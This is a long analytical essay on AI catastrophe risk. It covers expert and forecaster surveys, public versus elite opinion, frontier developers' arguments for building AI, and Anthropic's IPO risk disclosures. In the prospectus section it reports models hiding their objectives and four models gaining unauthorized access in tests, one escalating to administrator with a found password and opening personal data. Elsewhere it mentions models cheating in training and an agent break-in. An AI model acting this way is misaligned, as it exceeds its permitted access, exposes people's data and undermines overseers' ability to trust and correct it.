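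The 5% risk reported in the 2023 results covers both human extinction and futures in which people survive but permanently lose their power. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recalled that the headlines were variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Grace accepts that nobody can tell from the answers how much of the 5% is literal extinction, and she sees some signs that the share is small.

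Researchers' answers about timing are even more sensitive to wording. In the 2024 survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave the same chance by 2098. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

The most extreme example comes from an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), which Grace and colleagues discuss. College graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Some first saw the odds of other rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than the others' by a factor of nearly a million.

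Grace doubts that AI researchers would react like this. Someone who meant one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%, and the researchers who have thought most about the subject give slightly higher numbers than the rest. This is a good reply to the idea that 5% is a clumsy way of writing "almost zero". It's less convincing as evidence that researchers have a settled estimate, because their answers about tasks differ so much from their answers about occupations.

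When O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) let more than 4,000 AI researchers name any worry they liked, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, as Portfolio notes. Only 4% of the people contacted replied, so this evidence is weaker than that from AI Impacts. The two results are still compatible, because researchers can take existential risk seriously without making it their main concern, just as American voters can think extinction likely without ranking AI among their top two issues.

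### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, a US non-profit, collects predictions that it can later check. It asks both experts and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions but usually no special knowledge of AI. In a tournament it held in 2022, the experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI this century was about 3%, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* also cites the experts' figure.

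The 3% figure differs from AI Impacts' figures partly because the tournament asked only about extinction and set a deadline. The gap between the institute's experts and superforecasters is harder to explain, since both groups answered the same question. The experts may know something the superforecasters don't, or people who expect AI to be dangerous may be more likely to become experts on its dangers, and researchers can't settle this by waiting to see which group was right.

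The institute now runs a standing group called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In late spring 2026 it asked the panel about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of the world's population, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. Bloomberg considered the institute's surveys the best attempt it knew of to estimate the risk, and concluded that AI would probably not kill everyone but that the odds were still worryingly high.

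Other LEAP questions concern political harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts saw a roughly 25% chance, conditional on rapid AI progress, that two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. Without that condition, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay at about two.

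The institute once made a similar mistake. It asked LEAP members to predict what share of their fellow members would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average prediction was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after critics objected, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The predicted share of members can differ greatly from the probability of rapid progress. If every member were sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the average prediction would be 23%, even though they all expected most of the panel to choose a different scenario.

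The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk to be more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if AI development continued as usual. This sounds much gloomier than the forecasters' view but doesn't contradict it, because the experts were also counting events far smaller than extinction. Their definition of a catastrophe included financial losses of over $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause. With practical safety measures in place, they thought only five of the risks would stay above 10%, among them weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralization of power.

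### Where experts and the US public differ

For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew Research Center asked the same questions of US adults and about a thousand US-based AI experts, whom it found through AI conferences. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

The two groups differed most on job loss. In the same survey, 56% of the public and 25% of the experts were extremely or very concerned that AI would lead to it. The public was also more worried that AI would weaken connections between people (57% compared with 37%). The groups hardly differed on some other dangers. Inaccurate information from AI worried 66% of the public and 70% of the experts, and bias in AI's decisions worried 55% of each. Similar shares of the public (58%) and the experts (56%) were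 more afraid that the US government would regulate AI too little than too much.

Experts see many of the same dangers as the public but expect larger benefits. Frequent users of AI in the Annenberg survey similarly combined fear and hope. The AI Impacts results also fit this pattern, since the researchers' top concern was false information. In 2024, 83% of them thought AI's help in spreading it deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI system with badly set goals.

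The public is more pessimistic about AI than the experts, even though it generally expects slower progress. In LEAP, members of the public predicted less progress than the experts on 71% of the questions, according to Portfolio. For example, the experts thought that generative AI would assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. If the experts are right about the pace, many Americans who worry about AI also underestimate how fast it will progress.

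In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 55% of researchers said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, either to a large extent or almost entirely. Yet the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or a similar outcome. A researcher who holds both views must think that the public is worried about the wrong things, or for the wrong reasons.

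### What legislators and officials have said and done

For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local officials in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The officials expected AI to bring more surveillance, misinformation and political polarization, but also more innovation. Many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. A majority supported federal oversight. Democrats favored regulation more than Republicans did in both surveys, but Republican support rose to a majority in the second.

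This is useful evidence because the officials answered a standard set of questions in private. However, local officials don't write national AI law, and the second survey is three years old.

Legislators' votes on AI do not directly show how dangerous they think it is. In March 2024 the European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act by 523 votes to 46. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Both majorities were far larger than any in the opinion polls, but both votes involved other issues. The AI Act covers matters as different as hiring software and the most capable general-purpose models. Senators could vote to drop the ban to protect children online, protect musicians from imitation or defend the powers of the states, without considering the risk of losing control of AI.

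By December 2025, more than 100 UK parliamentarians had backed a call by the campaign group ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The text they supported warned that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. Their signatures are some evidence of what they believe, but the count gives only a minimum number of supporters in Parliament. The House of Commons alone has 650 members, and someone who did not sign may disagree, may never have seen the text or may avoid petitions altogether. Campaigners also approach the people most likely to agree, so the signatures are almost no guide to the views of the rest of Parliament.

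By September 2026, Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump, were both calling for federal action on AI, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But Trump favoured fast development. Little federal action had followed, and the House of Representatives was in recess until November.

The alliance shows that a politician can demand action on AI from either end of American politics. It's weak evidence about Congress, because Bannon isn't a member and Sanders is only one senator. It is also easier to agree that the government should act than to agree on a law. A senator who mainly fears for workers' wages and an activist who mainly distrusts technology companies could want quite different bills.

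### Two reasons why elites and the public might disagree

Elites may hold different views from the public because the two groups differ demographically. Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) combined 162 comparisons from experiments on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and also used four decades of foreign policy surveys. Elites and citizens reacted to the experiments more similarly than political scientists tend to assume. Much of the gap in their attitudes came from characteristics such as education, age and sex, rather than from elites' special knowledge.

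In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, support for regulating AI rose with age, education and income. Legislators tend to be older, better educated and richer than their voters, so they should favour regulation more than average. But the survey's elite respondents insisted less on safety than others did, and were more supportive of giving authority to governments rather than companies. A parliament that resembled them would regulate AI willingly but be less cautious than the public wants. This is only a rough, indirect test, since the researchers did not interview legislators and describe the comparison as exploratory.

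In Pew's survey, 63% of male AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the US, compared with 36% of female experts. Because most AI experts are men, this difference widens the gap between experts and the public, but it doesn't fully explain it. Female experts were still twice as likely as US adults in general to expect a positive effect.

Politicians may also be wrong about what voters want. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron's *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018) drew on surveys of 3,765 American politicians, who estimated how many of their constituents supported particular policies. In 2014, state-level politicians in both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans did so most. The researchers suggest this was partly because Republican citizens were more likely to contact their legislators.

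That study did not include AI among its nine issues, so applying the result to AI is guesswork, but the mechanism is plausible for AI too. A legislator who hears about AI mostly from companies could underestimate public demand for rules, and one whose constituents are fighting a data centre could overestimate how much they care about AI in general.

To find out whether legislators understand voters' views on AI, researchers would have to ask them what share of their constituents want stricter rules, compare the answers with polls, and also ask how many constituents would change their vote over the issue. Only 6% of the voters in The Argument's poll put AI among their top two issues, so a legislator who does nothing about AI may still understand the voters well.

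## Why developers say they build what they call dangerous

The heads of the frontier developers mostly justify building a technology they call dangerous by saying that someone else would build it anyway, and less carefully. Altman made this argument in 2015, before OpenAI existed, and Amodei has since developed it in the most detail. Whether the argument holds depends on how much one more competitor speeds up the race, which nobody has measured.

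### Early warnings

In October 2014 Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. Altman wrote much the same about superhuman machine intelligence on his blog in February 2015. That May he told Musk by email that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. The two men helped found OpenAI that December. The email became public years later, in a legal dispute between them.

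Amodei describes his reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He was working on AI's risks by 2016 and wondered whether he should be in the field. Part of his answer was that the size of the danger depends on how people build AI, so a company that built it carefully could reduce the danger for everyone. He and other OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic in 2021. Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month halt and launched xAI a few months later.

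Amodei's warnings became more urgent in 2026. He published a long essay on the risks in January, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported his view that superhuman intelligence could do civilization-level damage unless people intervened quickly and wisely. He also called humanity's passage through this period "inevitable", a word his critics later disputed.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

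On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading developers published a one-sentence letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (6abc, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day. The total later passed 1,290, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, and the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

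Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter's signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary. Someone who thought a slowdown would probably never be necessary could still have signed, so the headlines about a slowdown overstated what the letter asked for.

OpenAI's position was similarly conditional. It said in a statement that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", as reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

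### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned that month, explained his reasons in a series of posts on X. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded moderate in the press admitted their fear in private.

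In posts quoted by Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, Coxon said that many OpenAI staff carried on because they had not grasped what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had grasped it, but believed they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble". Anthropic's founders had given much the same reason for starting the company.

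His evidence about private conversations is second-hand, and he had been at Anthropic for a few months at most. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, rather than on safety, as paddo (2026) points out in *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post on the resignation. But he left before earning any Anthropic shares, and several people still working there supported his account.

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, as Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reported. The estimate was his own, not Anthropic's, and he considered the risk from current models low, according to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*.

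Hubinger was estimating the chance that everyone dies within ten years. Other researchers have given similar numbers, but for a broader outcome over a longer period. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, more than four in ten respondents gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of human power, either within a century or with no deadline.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier" and the replies

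Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) four days after Coxon resigned, and gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were now helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

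He proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law prevented such agreements. Third, the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states. He and Coxon agreed much more about the danger than about the remedy. He did not propose to halt training, while Coxon had said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

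Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were then so weak that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn plenty from current models. This is a reasonable argument about research, but governments could also have used the extra time to set up the evaluators and international agreements that he now wants.

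In a CNN interview that weekend, Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* reported that he declined to give a probability of disaster because it would make the outcome sound like "a roll of the dice", when he thinks it depends on what companies and governments do. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quoted him as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks.

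Altman replied that he agreed with Amodei about pacing and that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to address Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

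Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had taken a different line in August, a month before the essay, when he stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. President Trump rejected a slowdown, which made the second step much harder.

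The agreement among the companies was limited. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that by 25 November Amodei was accusing rival AI leaders of "vibes-based" positioning.

### The argument, step by step

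The developers' statements add up to an argument with four premises:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not this company does.
2. The outcome will be safer if a careful company is at the front.
3. A company needs to be at the front to influence the rules and to do the most useful safety research.
4. By taking part, the company does not speed up the race so much that it cancels the gain.

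If all four are true, a company that wants to make AI less dangerous should build it. A critic can undermine this argument by refuting any one of them, although the third matters less, since a careful company might still make its own models safer without influencing anyone else.

### Would someone else build it?

Powerful AI would probably still arrive if any single company decided on its own to stop building it. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its rivals would still have their data centres and could hire its researchers, and Chinese developers would carry on too. Amodei argues that not building the technology either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

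The argument also depends on powerful AI arriving about as soon, and in about as dangerous a form, if one developer withdrew, which is less certain. Alberto thinks that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier. If he is right, the withdrawal of either one could considerably change the pace of development.

Dave Karpf denies that anything about AI's future is inevitable. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that regulation changes which uses of a technology make money, and therefore what companies build. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about states. They argue that China may not be racing yet, so an American effort to win could provoke the race that was supposed to justify it.

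AI companies could prevent more together than any one of them could alone. Each developer can truthfully say that the others would continue if it stopped, and all of them can keep building for that reason. Amodei's plan assumes that agreements could change this. thezvi reads Anthropic's share prospectus as saying that, apart from accepting evaluators, the company will not pace its development unilaterally.

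One test of how much Amodei relies on this premise is whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to answer this question and suspects he would say no. In November Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", citing AI's benefits and his belief that it can be built safely. If he would refuse even a universal pause, he is building AI partly because he wants it to exist, not only because of his rivals.

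### Does a careful company make the outcome safer?

The best argument for this premise is that the risks depend on ordinary engineering. Whether a criminal can use a model to plan a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developer builds and how well the developer tests them. Amodei says the risk of losing control of AI likewise depends on how carefully a developer trains a model, how well it can inspect the model's workings and whether it is willing to hold the model back. He adds that well-built AI could help defend people against badly built AI.

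But being careful helps less if nobody knows what to do, and Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence. thezvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei never explains why he thinks they will do the same for much more powerful ones. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what would convince him of that.

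Incidents in 2026 also suggest that careful companies make some of the same mistakes as others. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic had incidents similar to the Hugging Face break-in, though less severe. According to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*, he told CNN that when developers look back at such behaviour, they find they had mistakenly included training environments that encouraged models to cheat. The premise is therefore quite strong for misuse of current models, but mostly a hope for superintelligence.

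### Does influence require being at the front?

Amodei calls his way of influencing other companies a "race to the top". When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's quick promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators is a public example of the same effect, though Altman may have had other reasons.

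Access to models also matters, because outsiders who want to study the most capable systems depend on the companies that own them. Outlook India reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but that Anthropic did not give the institute its own latest model. Governments are slow as well. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If rules arrive late, the leading companies' choices in the meantime matter more.

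Still, a company doesn't have to lead to have influence. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top works to some extent from behind, and thezvi argues that Anthropic could pursue it from second place. If a company in second place did less to push the frontier forward, Anthropic could contribute less to the danger and still keep much of its influence. People can also have influence without building anything. Coxon drew more public attention to the danger by leaving Anthropic than most researchers do by staying, and Senator Sanders responded by announcing a bill to pause AI development.

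### Does taking part speed up the race?

A defender can say that one more company changes little, because investors already want to fund AI and customers already want to buy it, so a newcomer mostly takes business from its rivals. The newcomer might even slow AI development at times. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

However, he admits that being ahead "accelerates the field". thezvi objects that rivals may adopt Anthropic's safety practices, but they also work faster to catch up with its models.

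The history of the industry gives this objection some weight. OpenAI began partly so that someone other than Google would develop AI first, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to build AI more carefully. Both groups joined the race because they thought it was dangerous, and their companies now lead it. This doesn't prove that they made the race faster overall, since nobody knows how quickly Google and others would have moved without them.

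### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careful company stays out. If the company takes part, it has a 25% chance of leading, and the risk is then 12%. In the other 75% of cases it fails to lead but has still made the race faster, so the risk is 22%. The total risk is

0.25 × 12% + 0.75 × 22% = 3% + 16.5% = 19.5%.

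This is slightly less than 20%, so the company does some good by taking part. If the faster race raises the risk to 23% instead of 22%, the total becomes 3% + 17.25% = 20.25%, and the company does harm. The turning point is a risk of about 22.7%.

In general, let *p* be the chance that the company leads. Taking part reduces the total risk when

*p* × (risk if it stays out − risk if it leads) > (1 − *p*) × (risk if it joins but fails to lead − risk if it stays out).

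The left side is what the company can expect to gain by leading, and the right side is what it can expect to lose by speeding up a race that someone else wins. Small changes to any of the numbers can reverse the answer:

| Chance of leading | Risk if it leads | Risk if it joins but fails to lead | Total risk | Compared with 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12% | 22% | 19.5% | Lower |
| 25% | 12% | 23% | 20.25% | Higher |
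| 25% | 15% | 22% | 20.25% | Higher |
| 30% | 12% | 23% | 19.7% | Lower |

Other invented numbers would make the result less sensitive to small changes. If a careful leader cut the risk from 20% to 1%, for instance, the company could do quite a lot of harm in the other cases and its overall effect would still be positive. But nobody knows which numbers are realistic, and expert surveys can't help much when a single percentage point changes the result, as it does in the earlier example. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the average estimate moved by about three percentage points depending on how the researchers asked the question.

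The people who make this estimate also have reasons to err in favor of joining. A founder is likely to think his own company is unusually careful and has a good chance of winning. If four companies each put their chance of leading at 40%, their estimates add up to 160%, so at least some of them are too confident. All four could still use the formula to justify joining.

The calculation also leaves out the benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Someone who gives such benefits enough weight could favour building AI even if it raised the total risk. But that is a different argument from saying that building it reduces the danger, and it makes it more important to ask who agreed to accept more risk in exchange for the benefits.

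### The objection from consent

Even if a company lowered the total risk, it might have no right to take the gamble, because nobody asked the people who would die in a catastrophe caused by its model. Coxon objected to leaving such a decision to "a private company's Slack" (its internal chat system). Karpf says Amodei may well be right to want a slower pace, but that neither he nor the rest of the industry should set it.

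The usual reply is that staying out also exposes people to risk. In the first version of the example, they face a 20% risk if the careful company abstains and a 19.5% risk if it takes part, and they have consented to neither. A company that avoids direct responsibility by staying out, but leaves everyone else less safe, hasn't obviously treated them better.

This reply has two weaknesses. It depends on the numbers, so at 20.25% the company has both acted without people's permission and put them in more danger. It also treats causing a risk as no worse than failing to prevent one, a view many people reject. Suppose a man installs an untested boiler in a stranger's basement because he expects a worse installer to arrive next week. If it explodes, few people would fully excuse him, even if he was right about the other installer.

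However, if the objection requires everyone's agreement, it would also rule out airlines and power stations, which put people at risk without asking each of them. Societies usually let a public authority decide which risks are acceptable and hold companies to its rules. A more defensible form of the objection is that a company needs this kind of public permission before it takes a large and irreversible risk with other people's lives.

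Amodei accepts part of this. He told CNN that the technology "belongs to all of us", and in November he proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Until such legislation passes, companies are taking the risk without permission, but he argues that they should set standards voluntarily in the meantime because laws take time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

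Developers also can't easily claim that the public has silently agreed. Most Americans in the Future of Life Institute's poll wanted them to hold off on superintelligence for now. A poll isn't a vote, and the institute campaigns for a ban, but no developer has pointed to a comparable majority in favor of going ahead now.

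## How far developers' warnings match their conduct

Frontier developers' conduct in 2026 is good evidence that their warnings are more than publicity or legal cover, but much weaker evidence that they would give up growth to avoid the dangers they warn about. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work, but mostly after embarrassing incidents, and in November Anthropic sold more than $90 billion of shares to help pay for more powerful models.

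### Five explanations for the warnings

The simplest explanation is that the people who give the warnings believe them. In a post quoted by the news site The State of AI, Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

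Others think the warnings are advertising, because saying that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful. *The State of AI* argues that for years Anthropic had little to lose by discussing existential risk, and that doing so set it apart from its competitors. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, adds that investors may stop applying normal business measures to a company that claims to be building humanity's last invention.

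David Sacks, an investor in President Trump's circle who wants faster AI development, has long accused Anthropic of using safety fears for political advantage, as Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) recounts. In this view, the developers want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

O'Sullivan mainly complains that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, such as the algorithms that direct warehouse workers' movements. He also argues that it makes company leaders look like humanity's indispensable guardians. He calls Anthropic's promises of safety "elaborate safety theatre".

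The last explanation is legal. A company that has warned investors about a danger is harder for them to sue when the danger arrives.

Several of these could be true at once. A founder can believe a warning and also notice that it attracts customers.

### What each explanation predicts

A costly signal is an action that is evidence someone means what they say, because it would hurt them if they didn't. A restaurant owner who says his kitchen is clean proves little, because the owner of a dirty kitchen would say the same. Letting customers walk in unannounced is better evidence, because the owner of a dirty kitchen would lose customers by doing so. But even a large sacrifice proves nothing if an insincere person would gain more from it than they lost.

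| If the warnings are mainly | The company should |
|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Accept losses for the sake of safety, even when nobody forces it to |
| Advertising | Warn loudly while this attracts customers and investors, and stop when it drives them away |
| A bid for rules that burden smaller rivals | Support rules with high fixed costs, and oppose rules that bind only the largest developers |
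| A distraction from present harms | Talk about extinction and avoid job losses, surveillance and misuse |
| Protection against legal blame | Put its warnings in legal documents and admit as little as possible elsewhere |

The first row is the hardest to test. A developer who thinks careless rivals would take its place could sincerely fear AI and still refuse to slow down.

### What Anthropic told investors

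Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to sell shares to the public, became public on 26 October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News) reports that 93 of its 335 pages covered risk factors, the dangers to investors that a company must disclose. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts that section at about 69,800 words, the longest in a comparison of technology companies. The quantum computing company Quantinuum's section had 50,400 words and Meta's had 15,600.

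Most news reports quoted Anthropic's warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The full sentence, which Direct Message News reproduces, is more guarded. Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced systems could pose such risks without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security.

The passages on self-improving AI are more specific. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research, so a model that behaves badly could undermine the work meant to catch it. Nolan reports that Anthropic also said models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline. A model could also pass its flaws to its successors in ways "difficult to detect or remediate", according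 to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Some of this had already begun. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. The company said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

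Mills notes that Anthropic also told investors that its success depends largely on building the best frontier models, and that capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures. thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that self-improving AI is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Yet in November Amodei proposed legal speed limits on full self-improvement.

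His two positions are consistent, because a law would slow his rivals too. But the contrast was easy to criticise. Tegmark accused AI leaders of warning about self-improvement in public while boasting to investors that it was their "competitive advantage". Sacks, who disagrees with Tegmark about almost everything else, also argued that Anthropic was racing towards self-improvement faster than anyone.

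Anthropic amended the filing on 10 November, setting a price range of $70 to $78 a share and reporting results up to the end of September. The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November, according to Anthropic (2026). This allowed the sale to go ahead but was not an official judgement on the risks.

OpenAI has published nothing comparable. In June, O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that the company had submitted draft IPO paperwork to the SEC, which reviews such drafts in private. OpenAI said it might wait to go public because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". In November, The Business Times (2026), in *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*, expected OpenAI to list in 2027 at the earliest.

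### Why a long list of risks is weak evidence

SEC rules require a company to describe the important factors that make its shares a risky investment. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement misstates or omits something important. The company can be liable even for an innocent mistake, and its directors and the officers who sign the statement can also be liable. Companies face no comparable penalty for warning too much.

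Lawyers therefore have good reason to include almost every danger they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Quantinuum's list was almost three-quarters as long as Anthropic's.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sincere company would publish a warning like Anthropic's 95% of the time and an insincere one 85% of the time. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that Anthropic was sincere should raise that to only about 53% after reading the warning.

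The law does not fully explain the warnings, though. SpaceX, which develops AI through a subsidiary, used only 38 of more than 250 pages for its risk factors. The comparison is limited because SpaceX also sells rocket launches, while nearly all of Anthropic's business is AI. The State of AI makes a better argument for taking the document seriously by noting that officers and directors had to sign it. Their signatures suggest that they and their lawyers thought omitting existential risk was riskier than mentioning it, though this does not mean they expect a catastrophe.

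Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warning. Anthropic sold them at $83, above the planned range, and they closed the first day of trading at $97.17. These prices don't show that investors dismissed the warning, because someone who feared extinction would gain nothing financially by avoiding the shares. As thezvi observes, Anthropic's shares and its bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

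### What the prospectus leaves out

thezvi accuses Anthropic of playing down the danger. The prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. The charge is largely fair. The best-known sentence in the prospectus contains no estimate, although Hubinger has publicly given his own, and it presents the worry as something that various people have raised.

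The opposite complaint is that the prospectus neglects more ordinary harms. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) argues that job losses, rogue agents and concentrated power appear in the prospectus only as possible costs to Anthropic. For example, Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic listed opposition to data centres as a risk because regulators might respond with new charges. Chakravorti compared the prospectus with his own register of 103 AI risks and found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and no mention of people losing their skills through using it.

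A prospectus is written to inform investors, so these gaps aren't evidence that Anthropic is indifferent to everyone else. But they do mean that its 69,800 words of risk factors can't replace an account of how Anthropic's products affect the public, which Chakravorti wants the company to publish. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects.

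Anthropic wrote much more in its prospectus about misuse, jobs and data centres than about extinction. That also fits poorly with the idea that developers talk about extinction to distract people from present harms. O'Sullivan could reply that the distraction happens in the press and in government, whatever a company tells investors. Experiments on news readers can test that better than company filings can.

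### Warnings and refusals with a price

Legal protection is a good explanation for the warnings in the prospectus but a poor one for other warnings. Musk and Altman gave their first warnings before OpenAI existed, so it could not yet be sued. Public warnings can also weaken a developer's legal position by helping to show that it knew about the danger. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic told investors its own statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

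The early warnings are also evidence against the advertising explanation, because neither man had an AI product to sell. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since a warning can attract donors and staff to a project that doesn't exist yet.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is stronger evidence. The company refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases.

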